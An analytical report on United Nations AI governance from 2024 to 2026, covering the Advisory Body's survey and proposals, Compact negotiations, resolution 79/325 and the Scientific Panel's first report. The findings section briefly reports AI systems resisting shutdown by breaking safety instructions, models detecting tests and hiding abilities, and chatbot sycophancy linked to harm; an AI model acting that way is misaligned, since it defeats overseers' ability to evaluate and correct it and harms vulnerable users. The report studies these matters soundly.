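The Advisory Body also asked for a survey on AI risks. The technology envoy's office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. They used a five-point scale, from "not concerned" to "very concerned", to rate how much they worried that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

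Overall, 71 percent of respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would grow. The results for some specific harms were as follows.

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
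| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |

Respondents outside the Western group of countries were more worried about unintended autonomous actions (3.28 out of 5, on average) than those within it (2.95). This goes against the common idea that it is mainly people in rich countries who worry about loss of control. Women were more concerned than men about every kind of harm, and the 127 respondents who had trained or developed AI were slightly less concerned than the rest about most kinds.

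These numbers reflect the views of people the UN already knew more than the views of AI experts in general. The organisers drew up the invitation list from their own networks and those of the Advisory Body, then added people through referrals, especially in under-represented regions. Half the respondents came from the Western group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 members, and a fifth came from the United States alone.

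The wording of the question also limits what can be concluded from the low score for loss of control. Respondents rated their concern that harms would get worse in the period to November 2025, not how probable the harms were or how bad they could eventually be. Someone who feared a catastrophe in 2030 could honestly have given a low answer. The survey reasonably supports the Advisory Body's decision to concentrate on near-term problems, but it is weak evidence that longer-term ones could wait.

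### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven proposals, most of them aimed at more than one gap.

| Proposal | What it would do | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter reports on new dangers | Governments know less about AI than the companies that build it |
| Policy dialogue | Bring all states together twice a year with companies and civil society | No existing forum on AI governance includes every country |
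| Standards exchange | Keep a common register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems | Words such as "fairness" and "safety" have no agreed meaning |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that share training, computing power and data | National and regional efforts are scattered and short of money |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing power, data sets and testing tools | No existing fund has the scale or mandate to do this |
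| Global AI data framework | Set principles and model agreements for the data that developers use to train AI | Rules differ between countries, and data on many populations is missing |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | No part of the UN deals with AI as a whole |

The proposed scientific panel would have 30 to 50 unpaid members and an initial term of three to five years. It would mostly summarise research instead of conducting its own. The Advisory Body took inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports give climate negotiators a common set of facts, but it warned against copying any existing model directly.

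The policy dialogue would discuss the panel's findings, as governments discuss the IPCC's at climate conferences. It would meet twice a year, with one meeting focusing more on AI's opportunities and the other on its risks. States could also use it to report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies, but reporting would be voluntary, and governments are usually reluctant to disclose their failures. Member states made the most progress on these two proposals, creating a panel and a dialogue in August 2025.

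The standards exchange would compare AI standards and look for missing ones, while the existing bodies would go on writing them. By June 2024 the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 standards related to AI, but they had no common vocabulary. A company could meet one body's standard for transparency without doing what another body, or a regulator, meant by the word.

The network and the fund were meant for countries that cannot afford to develop or adapt AI themselves. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though this is an imperfect measure because most of those clusters lack the chips used for advanced AI. The Advisory Body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by sharing otherwise idle machines, adapting open models to local needs, and training officials and researchers. It did not promise poorer countries access to the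 most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggled to obtain. It hoped for at least one or two centres in every region.

The Advisory Body roughly estimated that the fund would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including donated services. It expected companies to contribute, which looks optimistic given the figures it published for the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development goals in general. That fund had received $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024.

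The Advisory Body proposed the data framework partly in response to comments that the interim report paid too little attention to how AI developers obtain and conceal training data, and that these practices could threaten people's rights and concentrate wealth. The framework would include common standards on where training data comes from, model agreements for sharing it, and "data trusts", in which trustees control access on behalf of the people who supply the data. It addresses only part of the criticism, because it would create no new rights over data and the group said its results need not be binding law.

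The experts recommended a small new AI office that would report to the Secretary-General, work only on civilian AI and borrow some of its staff from other UN agencies. This is not surprising, since the Secretary-General chose the experts and their secretariat was in his envoy's office. But they also argued that one office could serve all the new bodies more cheaply than several organisations could, and that an office at the centre of the UN would not favour any single agency.

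### An atomic energy agency for AI?

In July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls for a new, more powerful UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under his terms of reference for the Advisory Body, its second report might include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of an international AI agency.

The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries receive help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and in return accept inspections and promise not to use the technology for weapons. Some 182 states have signed comprehensive agreements, and a state that breaks its promises risks action by the Security Council. The bargain is attractive for AI because poorer countries want computing power and skills, which an agency could offer in exchange for following safety rules. The Advisory Body also pointed out that leading scientists had been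 among the strongest advocates of limits on nuclear technology, as they later were with AI.

The main objection is that inspectors would have much less to count with AI than with nuclear technology. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which are unevenly distributed around the world, and states control much of the equipment. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The Advisory Body thought that AI weapons would be neither, and that the term "AI" was too vague to define what an agency should inspect.

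A defender of the analogy could reply that inspectors should count computers instead of programs. This might let an agency oversee the training of the most capable systems, but it would not help much with their later use. According to the Advisory Body, two countries had half of the world's largest data centres, and one company in the global South had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model. Buildings and budgets of that size are hard to conceal. But once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run it elsewhere.

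Consent is probably an even bigger obstacle. The IAEA's comprehensive inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which sites to open. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because the most capable systems are mostly there. Both would have to let inspectors into their companies' data centres, and either could veto any Security Council attempt to punish it for refusing. In Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, Gill saw an urgent need to deal with AI's risks, but the UN accepted that member states would first have to align their policies and interests.

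The Advisory Body decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. It had concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an organisation with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new institution. It preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

It also found examples of international rules that work without nuclear-style inspections. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. In civil aviation, states enforce common safety standards by restricting access to their markets. Market restrictions might suit AI better than inspections, since a government can block a product's sale on its territory even if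 it has no say over where the product was made. Unlike aviation technology, though, general-purpose AI is not well understood, and its civilian uses cannot easily be separated from military ones.

The Advisory Body left open the possibility of creating an agency later. It listed what one might do, including setting safety standards, investigating serious incidents and checking that states met their obligations, but it did not propose a form or a timeline. It also suggested developments that might justify creating one, such as uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence".

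In the same passage, the group warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. It proposed that experts watch for danger, possibly through the scientific panel, and that member states decide whether to act. The plan's serious weakness is that it does not say how much evidence would be enough to act, and the governments with the most advanced AI would have the most reason to ask for more.

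## What governments agreed and how they voted

Governments acted on the Advisory Body's ideas mainly through two texts, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025. They adopted both by consensus, so there is no roll-call record of who supported them. Over successive drafts, the proposals for studying and discussing AI survived, while most of those that came with money, deadlines or obligations were weakened or dropped.

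### From one sentence to a first draft

Guterres first proposed the Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 United Nations report on the future of international cooperation. He wanted governments, companies and civil society to agree on shared principles for digital technology, covering subjects such as internet access, personal data and misleading content. He listed AI last, in a single sentence that said the Compact could also "promote regulation" of AI to align it with shared global values.

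Guterres suggested that leaders adopt the Compact at a Summit of the Future in September 2023, but governments held the summit a year later. The delay probably helped him on AI, because a 2023 summit would have taken place before he appointed the Advisory Body, and negotiators would have had to write an AI section within months of ChatGPT's release.

In a 2023 United Nations policy brief on the Compact, Guterres wrote that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were explainable and reliable, and that industry self-regulation was not enough. He asked governments to start a joint research effort with industry on making AI safe, set up an advisory body, and work with developers on reporting cases of harm.

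He went further in two suggestions, saying that governments should "consider mandating" that a minimum percentage of investment in AI go to governance and to aligning AI systems with human values, and "consider prohibitions" on uses of technology whose effects they could not justify under human rights law. Both suggestions were more specific than anything he had said about civilian AI in his September addresses up to then, but he asked governments only to consider these measures.

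Guterres also wanted the summit to let him convene an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact. A UN leaflet on his proposals, *Summit of the Future*, listed the Forum and a new AI body among the things the Compact would deliver.

Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, with their diplomats holding consultations and writing the drafts. By April 2024 there had been 15 meetings and "deep dives" and more than 400 written contributions, according to *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a presentation by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The first text, or "zero draft", is dated 1 April 2024 (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024).

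The AI section of the zero draft left out the minimum share of investment and the prohibitions, and the draft also dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum. Governments began their first reading only on 12 April, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *Global Digital Compact zero draft outlines objectives, ways to achieve them*. Guterres's strongest ideas on AI had therefore disappeared before line-by-line bargaining started. The co-facilitators had been listening to governments for over a year and probably knew that these ideas had little support.

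### What negotiation removed

The zero draft was still fairly ambitious. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital welcomed the draft as comprehensive and applauded its emphasis on human rights. Governments then negotiated for five months, and the operative verbs show how the commitments on AI changed.

| Point | Guterres's brief, 2023 | Zero draft, April 2024 | Final Compact, September 2024 |
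|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Ensure" that AI is safe and under accountable human control | "Govern" emerging technologies, including AI | "Enhance" international governance of AI |
| Expert body | States should "establish" an advisory body that meets regularly | States commit to "establish" a scientific panel that will "issue" reports every six months and "provide" early warning | States will "establish" a scientific panel, with no timetable and no early-warning role |
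| Money | States should "consider mandating" a minimum share of AI investment for governance | States "request" Guterres to "establish" a global fund, with a target of $100 million | States "request" Guterres to "develop" voluntary financing options |
| Banned uses | States should "consider" prohibitions | None | None |

The verb in the first row changed in stages. It was "strengthen" in the United Nations' revised draft of 15 May and "enhance" in its second revision of 26 June. A promise to "govern" a technology commits governments to doing so, whereas almost any meeting or training course could count as progress on a promise to "enhance international governance". The draft had also recognised the "central role" of the UN in supporting international AI governance. In the final text, the UN has "an important role", which leaves more room for the G7, the OECD and other groups.

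States cut back the proposed fund more than any other proposal. In the zero draft, Guterres was to set up the fund on his own authority and open it in 2025 to pay for data sets, computing power and training. Although contributions would have been voluntary, states replaced the fund with a request for options, and in July 2026 Guterres was still preparing his recommendations.

The dialogue stayed in the final text, but its participants changed. The zero draft described a yearly exchange among experts from civil society, universities, companies and AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. The final version involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which makes the meeting more political and probably less technical. The change also suits the many countries that have no safety institute from which to send experts.

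Some changes to the draft Compact responded to poorer countries' complaints. The final text requires "balanced geographic representation" on the Scientific Panel, a phrase absent from the zero draft's AI section. The requirement addresses the gap in representation that the Advisory Body described.

The drafts don't identify which government asked for which change, so they don't show whether the United States was responsible for the loss of the fund, or China for the loss of early warning.

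### The American and Chinese resolutions

While Sweden and Zambia were preparing and negotiating the Compact, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each led a General Assembly resolution on AI. The US resolution, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China's, 78/311 of 1 July 2024, was on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each had more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

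The American text called on states to stop using AI systems they could not operate in compliance with international human rights law. This is close to the prohibition Guterres had suggested in 2023, which the Compact omitted. Governments were apparently willing to accept such language in a US-led resolution that was non-binding and named no particular system. The Chinese text was mainly about access and skills, the subjects on which developing countries had been most united.

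Neither resolution created an institution or a budget, but the two rivals' willingness to let each other's texts through made the Compact easier to conclude. UNESCO's members had already agreed their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the Assembly had adopted the two resolutions on AI earlier in 2024. Annalena Baerbock, as President of the General Assembly, nevertheless called the Compact the world's first common agreement on how to govern AI (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). It was the first of these texts to have heads of state behind it and the first to promise new UN bodies on AI.

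### The vote on Russia's amendment

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on subjects from disarmament to development finance, so its adoption depended on the Pact's. The outcome was uncertain until the last moment on 22 September 2024. Guterres had prepared three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*.

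Russia proposed an amendment that morning. According to the United Nations (2024), it called for non-intervention in any issue of national sovereignty and for the primacy of talks between governments, which would have reduced the role of civil society and companies. Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

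The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, replied with a motion that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran voted against it, according to the Russian news agency TASS.

Published accounts differ on what countries were voting on. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report describes 143 countries voting against the amendment itself, but the caption to its photograph, *Voting result* (2024), describes a vote on whether to take action. ABC News' account supports the caption. Governments could therefore set the amendment aside without declaring a view on sovereignty, which some of the 143 might have found awkward to declare.

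The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus. Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said Russia was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. TASS quoted his objections to passages on disarmament and on the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office. According to DW, he also complained that dissatisfied countries had been refused further negotiations. None of these complaints was about AI, so the 143 votes are evidence of support for the summit but only weak evidence of what governments thought of the AI section.

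Guterres had urged governments to show "maximum ambition". Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflict, told the news agency AFP that the Pact contained some good ideas but was not the revolutionary document Guterres had originally wanted, the Kyiv Post reported. The AI section fits that assessment, because governments promised two new bodies but postponed every question about who would sit on them, what they could do and who would pay.

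### The Scientific Panel under resolution 79/325

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that settled those questions. Consultations began in January 2025, according to the timeline on the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global* page, and at least four revised drafts followed the first. The UN General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

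The resolution creates a Scientific Panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its main task is to publish an annual summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with shorter thematic briefs when members think they are needed. Members synthesise and analyse existing research, but the resolution gives them no laboratory and no right to demand information from companies. For the newest systems, they therefore depend on what developers and outside testers choose to publish.

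Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue.

The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means the Scientific Panel may write that a safety test misses a certain kind of failure, or that a risk grows when companies release models in a certain way, but it may not tell governments to require a different test or forbid such releases. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a finding that no known safeguard works is close to a recommendation.

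The resolution gives the Secretary-General unusually strong power over the selection of members. He runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The nationality limit stops the United States and China from dominating the membership, although most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

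Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep the disclosure up to date if they join. On paper, these rules are stricter than the Advisory Body's, which relied on members serving in a personal capacity. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on what a member with a conflict must do. Employees of AI companies can serve, and two could come from the same company.

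### The Global Dialogue, military AI and money

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. It combines a plenary open to governments and others, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the Scientific Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. It doesn't name frontier AI or loss of control, though either could come up under safe and trustworthy systems.

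A Dialogue usually produces a summary by its two co-chairs, which no government has to endorse. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, however, must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will contribute to a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The zero draft of the Compact had called for a review every two years from the 2025–26 session, so the new bodies gained some time before governments could reconsider them.

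Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies, and the exclusion became tighter during negotiations. The opening paragraph of the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) noted only that the Compact's commitments were for the non-military domain. The third revision stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, the exclusion also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this did not change afterwards.

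The UN's scientific body on AI therefore cannot assess states' use of AI in armed conflict, one of the dangers that most worried the experts surveyed by the Advisory Body. The exclusion is defensible, because the UN discusses weapons in separate disarmament talks and the military powers would probably have blocked a panel that could examine their programmes. But the same general-purpose model can write software for a bank or an army, and the resolution contains no guidance on where the civilian assessment of such a model should stop.

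The drafters also weakened the provisions on support for the two bodies. Under the first draft, Guterres would have set up a secretariat for them, drawing on the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The final resolution asks him to "facilitate" support "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN budgeting means no new money. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, and requires the UN to make these contributions public. A company may therefore help to pay for the Scientific Panel's work even if the Panel assesses its products.

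### How the climate panel differs

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had inspired both Guterres and the Advisory Body. In *Our Common Agenda* he cited it as an example of how expert bodies can keep international cooperation based on evidence. The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" is almost the IPCC's motto. The Scientific Panel's procedures, though, are very different from the IPCC's.

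The IPCC's 195 member governments control its work at several points. They agree the outline of each report and nominate many of the authors. Scientists then write the report and respond to thousands of comments from experts and officials. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that misstates the science, but every sentence in the summary must be acceptable to oil exporters and small island states alike.

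Governments have a say over the wording of IPCC reports, but resolution 79/325 gives them no comparable right over the Scientific Panel's text. Governments appoint the Panel's members, can comment when the co-chairs update the Assembly, and decide whether to renew the mandate, but the 40 experts decide what to publish.

Each arrangement has drawbacks. Line-by-line approval is slow, and critics of the IPCC argue that it produces cautious summaries. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, which would be too long to be useful for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that the length of software task that AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But a government that has approved a sentence about climate change finds it hard to dispute in later negotiations, whereas governments can dismiss the Scientific Panel's findings as the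 opinion of 40 individuals.

Because the members are independent of governments, they also have to settle their own methods. The IPCC, by contrast, follows detailed procedures that governments have agreed over decades. At the appointment meeting in February 2026, the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. This was sensible advice, since the resolution leaves all of these matters open.

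### Washington's objection and the appointment vote

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025 but attacked the idea behind it a month later. At the Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September, Guterres set out four priorities for governments, including building coherent global regulatory frameworks, Global Issues reported. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same meeting that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The Assembly held its launch meeting for the Global Dialogue the next day.

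Guterres meanwhile ran the open call for the Scientific Panel. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for its 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates before he drew up his list, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres called this review independent. It was independent of governments, but all three reviewers belong to the UN system, and the digital office is part of his own Secretariat.

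Guterres sent the Assembly 40 names for 40 places, as the resolution required, so governments could do little except accept or reject the list. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, speaking jointly with China, welcomed his recommendation and said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection.

The Assembly considered the list on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

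The American delegate called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Several governments answered her directly or indirectly. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates interdependence that no state can manage with its own rules alone. The European Union welcomed the appointments. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined its statement, so several close American allies openly disagreed with the United States. China asked the members to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

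The American charge of regulation doesn't fit the Scientific Panel well, because the panel is not allowed to recommend policies. It fits the Global Dialogue slightly better, because governments are supposed to agree on priorities there in 2027 and Guterres clearly wanted global rules. A more persuasive objection would be that scientific assessments create pressure for later regulation, as the IPCC's early reports did for climate treaties. Supporters of the Scientific Panel would probably agree and consider this a benefit.

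Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the Scientific Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing that person's links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. This early test of the conflict-of-interest rules exposed their main weakness, which was that the resolution gave governments no procedure for challenging a single candidate. A government that distrusted one candidate could abstain or vote against the whole list of 40.

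Guterres called the appointment "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". The Assembly established the panel and Guterres chose its members, so an Associated Press report in Newsday slightly overstated his role when it described him as having "established the panel". Choosing the experts may be his most direct influence on the UN's AI work, since they will serve for more than two years after he leaves office.

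### What became of the seven recommendations

Governments took up the Advisory Body's proposals very unevenly.

| Recommendation | What states adopted | What they altered or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A panel of 40 experts with three-year terms and an annual report | Close to the proposal, but with no explicit duty to warn of new dangers |
| Policy dialogue | A yearly Global Dialogue of up to two days | One meeting a year instead of two, and no system for reporting AI incidents |
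| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to work together | No exchange and no common register |
| Capacity development network | Promises of capacity-building through existing UN bodies and partnerships | No network, though Guterres later invited states to nominate centres for one |
| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | No fund and no target sum |
| Global AI data framework | A request for a UN working group on data governance in general | No model agreements or data trusts for AI training data |
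| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office, which led to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | The office covers all digital technology and grew out of the existing envoy's office |

Of the experts' seven proposals, states created the panel and the meeting largely as described, altered the office, and turned the other four into requests or general promises. The panel and the meeting cost little and cannot oblige a government to do anything. The fund and the network were much harder to agree on because they would have moved computing power or money from richer countries and companies to poorer ones.

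The sequence was also less tidy than it looks in the table. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel the "direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. But the Compact's zero draft already included a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, a global fund and a new digital office in April 2024, months before the Advisory Body's final report. The experts may have adjusted some of their recommendations to what diplomats were already negotiating. Ideas were moving between Guterres's staff, his experts and the negotiators at the same time, so it's hard to credit any one of them.

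### Reading a consensus

A UN text passes by consensus when no member state insists on a vote. A government can dislike the text, or even declare itself outside the consensus, as Russia did in 2024, without changing the result. The UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI also used the word loosely, describing its final report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, a procedure that can hide disagreement. That same morning, the United States forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It was the only country to vote against that resolution, with 114 in favour and 19 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United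 States let the AI resolution through, but less than six months later it called the two bodies that resolution set up an overreach. American officials may have thought in August that a panel with no powers and no budget was harmless, or their position may have hardened afterwards.

The supporters had different reasons for joining the consensus. The European Union stressed the Scientific Panel's independence and called the result a "strong signal" that the UN was still relevant. The Group of 77 and China said they had shown "considerable flexibility", but warned that this did not mean they had given up their main demand, help with building AI capacity. eTrade for all reported that Guterres, through his spokesman, called the decision a "pathbreaking milestone".

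In August 2025, governments agreed by consensus to an annual scientific report on civilian AI and a two-day meeting to discuss it. The consensus shows that no government was willing to block these measures, but not whether governments accepted them because Guterres had argued for them or because they required so little of them. The vote of February 2026 is stronger evidence of support, since 117 governments voted for the experts he had chosen, against the wishes of the United States, the UN's largest contributor. But they were approving a list of scientists, and none of them had to accept a rule about AI.

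## What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue did in their first year

By the end of September 2026, the Scientific Panel had published one report and one shorter brief, and the Global Dialogue had met once, for two days. The panel's 40 members did not meet until March, a month after the General Assembly appointed them.

### A report written in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It released the report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting opened, and plans a comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who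 won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Scientific panels usually take far longer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, takes three years, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts. The Scientific Panel left wide consultation with outside experts until after publication, and its report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the members wrote that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60 percent, the comparison is with 1940, and it covers only the United States. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". An outside reviewer would probably have caught these small errors.

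Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, coordinated the secretariat. It included nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, and three people from the United Nations University who helped with drafting and answered to the panel's members on content. Resolution 79/325 provided no new money, so the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain contributed, as did a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

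The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety, and mostly concerns general-purpose systems. The members left out military AI, as the resolution required, along with any chemical or biological misuse in the military domain.

### The main findings

The members found that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to test it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The length of software task that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. METR's later estimate, in November, was faster than that.

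Testing AI models has become harder. Their training data may have included the answers to public tests, and they now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of these tests. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and could hide their abilities. Companies design most of the safety evaluations of their own products, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

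The panel's members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The figures on concentration support what Guterres had been saying since 2024. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, and private companies produced 91 percent of notable models. The members argued that poorer countries lack access to AI and also lack the skills, computers and institutions to influence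 how companies build it.

A country can have full access to an AI system and still be unable to use it safely in a hospital if the system handles the local language poorly. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

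The Scientific Panel also found benefits, mostly from AI built for one task and used where other services already worked. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved scores on mathematics practice by 48 percent, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127 percent. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, which suggests it had been doing the work for them.

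An estimated 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The members also linked sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with whatever users say, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

Little of this was new to specialists, and the report matters more for who agreed to it than for its content. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but they come from countries including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and India, and they all broadly accepted a text that describes control of advanced AI as an unsolved problem.

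### Disagreements and gaps

The members described their task as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. They did this best in economics. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Growth forecasts differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than one percent to productivity over ten years. In one full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The members explained that forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much new work it will create.

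The Scientific Panel listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, AI's environmental footprint, and how far AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. It also found over 40 types of AI governance instrument but little evidence of how well any of them works. This gap in the evidence may be the most useful one for governments to know about, because many are now writing their own AI rules.

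The report omits loss of control from its list of gaps and does not describe how experts disagree about it. This is a weakness, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It is unclear from the text whether the members agreed among themselves or settled on wording that each of them could accept.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. The panel's report doesn't always avoid recommendations. It contains the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and the members suggest that Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI may help poorer countries and call a UN-based platform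 a promising place for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. These endorsements are mild, but they favour the UN and its Secretary-General, whose envoy ran the secretariat.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio had led a similar project before he joined the Scientific Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI and was written with the help of more than 100 experts. The series began at the request of the governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Under the rules for the series, which the British government published in *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and may note dissenting views in the text.

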